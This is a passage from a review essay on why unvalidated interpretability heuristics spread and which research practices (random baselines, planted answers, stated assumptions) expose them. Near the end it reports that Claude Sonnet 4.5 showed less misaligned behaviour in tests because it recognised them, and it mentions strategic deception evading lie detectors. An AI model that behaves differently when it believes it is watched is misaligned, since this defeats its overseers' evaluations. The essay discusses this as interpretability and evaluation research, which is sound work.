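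Two other results suggest how findings spread. Papers cite influential interpretability work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results, so a typical citation repeats a finding without checking it. Among survey respondents who work on other topics, 60% said interpretability gives them research ideas, and 59% said it helps them explain their own results. A finding used to explain results enters a paper after the method already works, so the method's performance doesn't depend on whether the finding is true.

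### Ease and popularity before rigor

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, studied what explainability research produces and how people choose from it. For the first part, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers in the field from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In a check of 25 answers, the model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time.

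According to these answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method, but only 11% formally define what the explanation is supposed to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar trends in a smaller check of 187 papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference in 2025. Without a formal definition, it is hard to say what would count as the method failing. The 77% is less informative, because new methods are also the usual contribution in the rest of machine learning, and the study includes no comparison with other fields of it.

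The survey results are consistent with the pattern in the table. Of the papers surveyed, 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, which corresponds roughly to the first two links, and 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical use. None of the reported percentages measures how often a paper tested whether the practical benefit came from the explanation.

In the second part, 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. They could give more than one reason for choosing the method.

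| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |

The sample is small, with 16 people citing popularity and 10 citing rigor, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Most respondents were using methods such as saliency maps to understand data or debug models, rather than designing an editing or unlearning method. Still, popularity is an unreliable reason to choose a method when its assumptions may be untested. If most users adopt a method because others have, a large number of users is not much evidence that any of them tested it.

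### One method and a few successes in genomics

*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) provides a larger sample, with 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that apply interpretability tools from machine learning to genes and proteins. A language model extracted the details from each paper's full text, and a manual check of 100 papers agreed with it 98% of the time.

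In 86% of the papers, the researchers used a single interpretation method. Nearly half relied on looking at the output and judging whether it made sense. Most reported one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, usually without saying how many others they had examined. In 2.81% of the papers, the researchers checked an explanation with a laboratory experiment.

Zhou, Huang and Li then tested what researchers can miss because of these habits. They trained three genomic models to predict where five proteins bind to DNA, and applied five interpretation methods to each model. For more than 88,000 of the sequences, they took the correct binding sites from a database of experimentally supported sites.

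The methods disagreed. Averaged over models and proteins, no two had a rank correlation above 0.4, and one pair's correlation was slightly negative. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, the region a method rated most important usually overlapped at least half of the true site in the plotted model. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for most sequences with every method, and the explanations seemed to follow the general composition of the surrounding DNA.

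Yet good examples were easy to find. A researcher who studied SP1 with one method and published its three best cases would have had a convincing figure and no sign of a problem. The same risk applies to methods for images and language. Early judgments of saliency maps also relied on selected pictures, and the claim about superposition in InceptionV1 relied on one circuit.

The survey's search terms included "attention mechanism" and "feature importance", so some of the 3,575 papers may use attention only as a part of the model, without seriously claiming to explain anything. Including such papers could inflate the share with weak validation, but it would not affect the experiments on the five proteins.

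### Which explanations fit the cases?

The most obvious explanation is that people take a working method as proof of the idea behind it. Orgad and colleagues defend a careful version of this inference, arguing that applying a finding provides "evidence that insights reflect genuine model behavior" and not artifacts of one analysis. Their examples of successful applications include ROME, steering and concept removal. An application can also expose a bad finding. FastV's did, but only after someone ran the random baseline.

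This explanation fits HINT, ITI and ROME well. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) says that methods such as ROME and MEMIT became mainstream because of their efficiency and "strong empirical performance", and it describes causal tracing as the step that locates effective positions to edit. The explanation doesn't fit sparse autoencoders, which spread mainly because researchers hoped to understand models with them. In later practical comparisons, simpler methods often did better.

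Averages explain only some of the seven cases. They account almost completely for the trust in causal tracing, and they partly hid FastV's uneven results across tasks. With HINT, however, average accuracy exposed the problem, and the breakdown by question type showed the one type of question where human cues had helped.

Ease of use explains why researchers reuse a heuristic better than it explains where the heuristic came from. *CounterMoral* used a library's default editing layer, and it dropped another editing method, MEND, after poor results that were probably caused by an implementation error in the library it used. In both cases, the software determined what the researchers tried. But training a sparse autoencoder on a commercial language model is hard, so ease doesn't explain why researchers do it. Kwon and colleagues also did more work than they had to when they ran causal traces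 on six versions of three models to justify the layers they edited.

Some researchers may also not have heard of the critique. The many recent papers that cite INLP without its improved alternatives fit this explanation. Other fields have the same problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) describes a study of fisheries research in which original articles received 17 times as many citations as their rebuttals. Some papers cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the original. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined replications that a leading economics journal published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Few papers cited the comments, and papers kept citing the originals at the same rate even when a comment had found a substantial problem.

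These studies show only that a published correction does little to slow the use of the work it corrects, not that citations favor bad work. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reanalyzed data on replications and found that reproducible papers were cited as often as others or more often, depending on the field.

Knowing the objection to a method doesn't always stop researchers from using it either. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes both sides of the debate over attention, then uses attention weights to explain which sentences of a legal case led to a prediction. To support this choice, it removes the most attended sentences and checks how the predictions change. Friedman and Song cite the critique of causal tracing and use tracing anyway, but they also try MEMIT on eight different ranges of layers with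 the same 1,000 facts. Both papers added a test, possibly because of the objection. This is a better outcome than the citation counts suggest, since they don't record such tests.

We would add another explanation, that the assumption often isn't written down. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) examined 10 papers closely and the abstracts of 30 more, and found no section in any of them devoted to the assumptions behind their causal claims. The sample was hand-picked, so we can't use it to estimate how common this omission is across the field. One of the paper's examples applies directly to causal tracing. Restoring an internal state can recover the right answer through a pathway that is normally dormant, and the size of the recovery doesn't show whether this has happened.

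Vocabulary makes the gap harder to see. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of 186 claims, a typical mismatch was a probe result reported as "the model encodes" a property. Such mismatches were equally common in abstracts and in the body of papers (53% in each), so reading past the abstract wouldn't have helped. They were less common in applied papers than in papers about circuits. Language models assigned most of the labels, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases aren't counted as mismatches.

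No single explanation covers all seven cases. Several apply at once to model editing: a method that worked, averages that agreed, a default in a popular library, and the verb "store", which implied more than the trace had measured. Perhaps that is why the model-editing heuristic has lasted so well since 2023.

### Why seven cases can't give a failure rate

We know about these cases because someone tested the heuristics and published the results, and we chose them because the results were interesting. All seven heuristics failed fully or partly, but we can't infer from this how often heuristics fail in general. A heuristic that passes its test usually becomes one row in an ablation table, and few people write about it. One example is the gaze data in GazeAct, which beat every substitute.

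There is also a bias in the other direction. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field publishes positive results almost exclusively, and that this distorts what researchers know about both existing and new methods. A student who finds that random layers work as well as the recommended ones may move on to another project without publishing the result, so an unknown number of failures are missing from the record.

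The delays in the table have the same problem. They run from one to three years partly because a heuristic from 2024 that someone will refute in 2030 can't be in the table yet. The methods that outsiders tested were popular and ran on models with public weights. Outsiders test obscure methods and methods used inside companies less often.

There are many other candidates. Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring a technique that fine-tunes a model's internal vectors instead of its weights, and with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Either credit could be fully deserved. To estimate how often such credit is deserved, researchers would have to pick methods at random, without knowing how the test would turn out, and run the missing comparison for each one. They could reasonably start with the roughly 150 method papers that Mosbach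 and colleagues identified.

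## Which research practices would reveal such dependencies sooner

In most of the seven cases, the method's developers could have run the decisive test themselves. Researchers have proposed several practices that would make such tests more common, and some have already exposed problems. The table gives our judgment of how well each practice would have worked in the seven cases. We made these judgments in hindsight, already knowing which comparisons to look for.

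| Practice | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline, same method | Saliency maps, token deletion, unlearning | Steering | Exposed problems in all three |
| Random baseline, optimized intervention | Steering | Token deletion, which has no edit to optimize | Exposed the problem in steering |
| Item-by-item comparison | Model editing | Sparse autoencoders | Exposed the problem in model editing |
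| Planted answers | Concept removal, unlearning, scores for sparse autoencoders | Saliency maps | Exposed problems in all three |
| Randomized network | Some saliency maps, scores for sparse autoencoders | Model editing | Exposed problems in both |
| Preregistration | None by itself | Any case where the plan omits the right comparison | A few informative studies |
| Stated assumptions | Sparse autoencoders | Model editing | Only a proposal |
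| Published negative results | None directly | Anything nobody has tested | Mixed |
| Checklist | Sparse autoencoders, in part | Saliency maps | Only a proposal |

### Random baselines that have a fair chance

The compute a random baseline needs depends on what the method does with each choice. Dropping random image tokens takes less compute than running FastV because it doesn't require the attention weights. Each random version of HINT requires another training run.

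A simple test shows how many random draws are enough. Draw $B$ random choices and count the number $k$ that do at least as well as the heuristic's choice:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the heuristic's choice would rank so high if it were one more random draw. If none of 20 random draws does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in the field, therefore points out that 20 draws can be enough to fall below the usual 5% threshold. In the particle-physics transformer, eight of 200 random sets of attention heads did at least as well as the chosen six, so $p$ is 9/201, or about 0.045.

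A small $p$ doesn't mean that the choice matters much. If random choices score between 90.0 and 90.2 and the heuristic's choice scores 90.3, the heuristic's choice scores higher than every random one but barely improves the result. Engineers also need to report the size of the difference.

ITI outperformed random heads by a wide margin in its own comparison, and only the optimized edit built by Wang and Veitch showed that random heads could work as well. That stricter baseline takes more work because it requires training an edit for every random set of heads.

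### Comparing items instead of averages

An item-by-item comparison tests whether the heuristic's score for each fact, token or head predicts what happens when an engineer acts on that score. To make this comparison for model editing, Hase and colleagues needed 5,868 edits, one for each of 652 facts at each of nine layers. That many runs would be impractical for a method that takes hours of training per item.

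*AvoKV-E* (2026) applies the idea to the tokens a language model keeps in its cache during long reasoning. It runs the next eight steps from the same point with and without a given token, and measures how much the model's predictions differ. Tokens with high attention were more often damaging to remove, with about 20% damaging in two high-attention groups, compared with a baseline of 9.6%. But damaging tokens were also overrepresented by a factor of 2.4 in one group outside the high-attention range, and a method that ranks tokens only by attention would tend to discard these. The analysis tested several groups separately, so a single significant group (p = 0.009) could be partly due to chance.

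Noise is the main weakness of such comparisons. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two measurements, meaning how well each agrees with a repetition of itself, the observed correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If two measurements have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a true correlation of 0.5 between them shrinks to 0.15. A researcher who sees 0.15 might wrongly conclude that the heuristic is almost useless. In their study of image patches, Zhou and colleagues trained their pixel decoder twice from different random starting points to estimate the measurement noise, and corrected for it on the decoder's side. Repeating some of the measurements takes little extra work and makes a weak correlation much easier to interpret.

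### Planting the answer in the model

Researchers can grade a heuristic directly if they have decided in advance what the model uses or where it stores something. Kumar and colleagues did this with little compute by training classifiers on data in which the concept couldn't help them classify. LACUNA took far more compute because Boglioni and colleagues continued training their models on a mixture that included 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 1.4 billion tokens of text about invented people. Storing a separate map of weights for every group of people would have taken too much memory, so they packed up to 32 maps into one number per weight.

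A planted answer also makes the model less realistic. Researchers don't know where ordinary training stores information, but training that forces it into chosen weights may produce a model that stores it in an unusual way. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a classifier could find signs of the special training in the weights. It reached an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. The weights therefore look ordinary, but facts in an ordinary model may not be scattered at random over 5% of its weights.

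### Dead salmons and randomized networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

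*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. It runs 300 sentences from movie reviews through the model and, without a correction, finds patterns of activation that correlate with sentiment. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

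Correcting for the number of tests is enough in this easy example. In harder cases, a probe may beat chance by a wide margin but do no better than it would on a random network. Researchers can discover this only by running the same analysis on a random network. The saliency maps that stayed much the same after a model's weights were scrambled are one example. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialized transformers.

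The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify three things: the questions about the model that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

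Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ for the model, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. In circuit research, a question might be what the model would output if everything outside a certain set of components were blanked.

Specifying which questions an explanation should answer might have helped with model editing, because an explanation can be accurate about restored states but inaccurate about edited weights.

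Several explanations can also fit the same results equally well. Suppose that either of two attention heads, A or B, is enough for a model to produce an answer. If researchers blank everything except A, the model still produces the answer, so A looks like the mechanism. The same test succeeds for B. More data from this test won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict its results equally well. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit and narrow them down with more varied interventions. Blanking A and B separately and then together would show that each can replace the other.

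These controls often take little compute. Shuffling labels, randomly rotating the activations or giving one block of layers new random weights requires at most one more run of the model per input. In the paper's test on probing, a comparison with randomized networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. This result is evidence for the control but not for the whole framework, which the paper calls tentative.

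A check against a randomized network mainly tests the first of the four links. It would not have exposed the problem with HINT, which used gradients similar to those that had passed such a check. It also would not have helped with causal tracing, because a random network contains no facts to trace.

### Choosing the test before seeing the results

In a preregistered study, researchers write down their hypothesis, data and criteria for success before they see the results. Zhou and colleagues used 48 images to fix the expected direction of their main relationship, then tested it on 72 others. They also specified the smallest correlation that would interest them, 0.15, and simulations indicated that the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

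This made their negative result informative. A small or noisy study could easily have missed a relationship between pixel decodability and causal importance, but theirs ruled out correlations above about 0.06 in one model and 0.01 in the other, at least on the noisy scale of their measurements. The approach required extra planning, simulations and images set aside for the final test.

Preregistration also keeps researchers from moving a threshold afterwards, such as the limit of 0.30 in the study of steering models toward emotions.

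However, preregistration alone would probably have caught none of the seven problems. Meng and colleagues could have preregistered their comparison of layers, and the averages would have confirmed their prediction. Preregistration helps most when researchers already know the right comparison but might interpret the result generously. Psychology adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, but that precedent isn't evidence that it would help in interpretability.

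### Writing down the assumptions

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state the conditions, called identification assumptions, under which their data support the claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu propose the same rule for interpretability, with five requirements for authors.

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
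2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what result would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

Their example is a 2023 study that found a group of attention heads in GPT-2 that identify the recipient in a sentence. It relied on activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from another run. The rule would have required the study to state that the group includes every pathway involved, and that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway. About a year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can mislead researchers by activating such a pathway.

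Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any paper they audited. Their audit began with one person coding ten hand-picked papers. Six discussed some assumptions. Three included a partial check, but none included a direct test that could have refuted an assumption. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's behavior, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Three others did so in part. The remaining two, both mainly about the failures of existing methods, kept the measure separate from the causal claim.

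Two people then coded 30 papers, but they saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so they were almost certain to find none. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a measure of success in place of an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu think the disagreement shows how unclear the papers are, but the coding rules may have been unclear too.

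If earlier papers on sparse autoencoders had followed the rule and stated the assumption that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, someone might have tested it sooner. Lin and Liu list this assumption and cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025), in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

For model editing, the rule would probably have missed the problem. Lin and Liu suggest three assumptions for activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing. None of them is the assumption that failed, which was that a layer with a strong effect is a good layer to edit. Researchers could fill in the whole template for an editing paper without mentioning it. They could also avoid the rule by dropping causal language, since Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims. Lin and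 Liu partly accept another objection, that researchers might paste in standard text, so reviewers would have to recognize empty statements.

Joshi and colleagues suggest the related habit of matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. For example, changing a layer's activations might make a model refuse more harmful requests. This would show that the change works on the prompts tested, but not that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new attempts to get around its safety training. Matching claims to evidence requires little more than careful writing, and it would have discouraged the claim that "layer 6 stores the fact".

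### Publishing what did not work

A published negative result can save other researchers from repeating a failure. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". In *LLMs Explain't*, they describe how two standard ways of explaining these models failed under added controls.

The researchers' first attempt used diagrams of attention between words, which rely on the vector at a word's position still representing that word in later layers. By the middle layers, the vectors had become much less similar to the original words. The diagrams still looked linguistically meaningful after they shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores. The paper gives no numbers for these results, so readers can't judge how large the effects were.

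In the second attempt, researchers trained a small model to predict human-listed properties of a word, such as what an animal eats, from the word's vector in BERT. Accurate predictions are supposed to show that BERT encodes the property. As controls, they shuffled the properties or replaced them with random noise. To estimate the highest score the procedure could reach, they had it predict each list of properties from itself. The first two rows below are F1 scores for the ten most likely properties, and the third is a rank correlation.

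| List of properties | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible, shuffled | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Shuffled properties scored only 33% to 41% as high as the real ones, so Abdelhalim and colleagues are wrong to write that they scored nearly as well. The shuffled scores still show that the structure of the list alone can produce a score well above zero. A researcher who compared 0.25 only with the 0.01 for noise would give the language model too much credit.

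In another control, they replaced correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal. The score on the McRae list fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the procedure is insensitive to meaning, but they left all the other properties intact, and those could account for most of the score. Researchers need to check a negative result like this as carefully as a positive one.

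Evidence is mixed on whether publishing such results changes what others do. Corrections in fisheries research and economics did little to slow citations of the original work, and INLP remains popular. But the negative result on HINT led Ying and colleagues to design VisFIS. In Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers, even by the stricter count, all six on sparse autoencoders used a success measure in place of an assumption, compared with two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known critiques of patching have made its users more careful, though so few papers provide only weak evidence for this.

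### A checklist and the question it leaves out

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for authors and reviewers of explainability papers. It asks whether a paper

- defines precisely what the explanation is supposed to achieve,
- makes claims that an experiment could refute,
- tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model,
- describes a concrete use, and
- evaluates the explanation in that use, with people where possible.

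They don't expect many papers to meet all five criteria, but they give published examples of each. The checklist takes some reviewing time, and the user studies are expensive. They propose it without testing whether it changes what authors do or what reviewers catch.

HINT would have done well on most of the checklist. Its developers had tested the gradients by masking regions of the image, and it had a concrete use with a benchmark. It also met the criterion that an experiment could refute its claim. Such an experiment was possible in 2019, but nobody had run it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets a somewhat stricter standard for claims used to debug a model, including predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

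When a paper uses an interpretability finding to design a method, we would also ask how the result changes if a random choice replaces the one the finding recommends. Reviewers can ask this without knowing much about interpretability. Asking this would have revealed the problem with HINT before publication, though not the one with ITI.

### The case for using whatever works

An engineer might reasonably reply that none of this matters if the method works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends a careful version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team starts from a real goal, such as ensuring that models don't behave differently when they are being tested. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress toward the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading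 the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behavior reappeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also uses this example to argue for research grounded in objective tasks.

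The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports its argument. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. It now thinks it learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it reduced its work on them.

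Testing methods on practical tasks would also have exposed the problem with FastV, which did worse than random selection on most tasks. It would not have exposed the problems with HINT or ROME, because both did well on their tasks. Trying simple methods first might have helped with HINT, since a loss that used no image regions worked almost as well, but someone would first have had to suspect that the regions didn't matter.

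The DeepMind team itself warns about proxy tasks, since a lie detector that recognizes only open admissions, such as "I should lie now," could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The evaluation-awareness example has a similar problem. If steering makes a model behave worse, it may have reduced the model's evaluation awareness or disturbed something else. The team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The cause matters because worse behavior produced by a side effect would reveal nothing about how the model behaves outside tests.

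*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook, but argues that a benchmark without a meaningful comparison can also produce false discoveries. We agree with the engineers when a method has one fixed use and the benchmark measures everything that matters for that use. That could be true of HINT on VQA-CPv2, but not of unlearning with the usual benchmarks.

### How early should researchers have to validate a finding?

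Strict requirements could also stop useful ideas too soon. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Neither offers data, but the first argument doesn't depend on its historical examples. If researchers had to show a practical benefit before publishing an observation, many that would later prove useful would never appear.

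In a recent example from the DeepMind post, Christina Lu and others, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, spent a month or two exploring what a language model's "Assistant" character is, without a precise goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then turned to practical tasks, such as testing whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. According to the post, the project might have failed if they had started with such tasks. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for a final check, but not very helpful while exploring.

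As a compromise, the DeepMind team aims to limit free exploration to about two weeks, after which the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they find none, they may extend the period once. The team also asks that the check not be phrased purely in interpretability terms. It considers "this feature seems to represent evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than a measured change in the model's behavior. *Dead Salmons* also leaves room for exploration, exempting work that only generates hypotheses from its requirements.

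Whoever first builds a method on a finding could be responsible for running a random baseline. Researchers who report that layer 6 has the highest score often have no editing method to test. The group that builds one already has the code, the benchmark and a result for layer 6, so it can run the same edit at layer 12.
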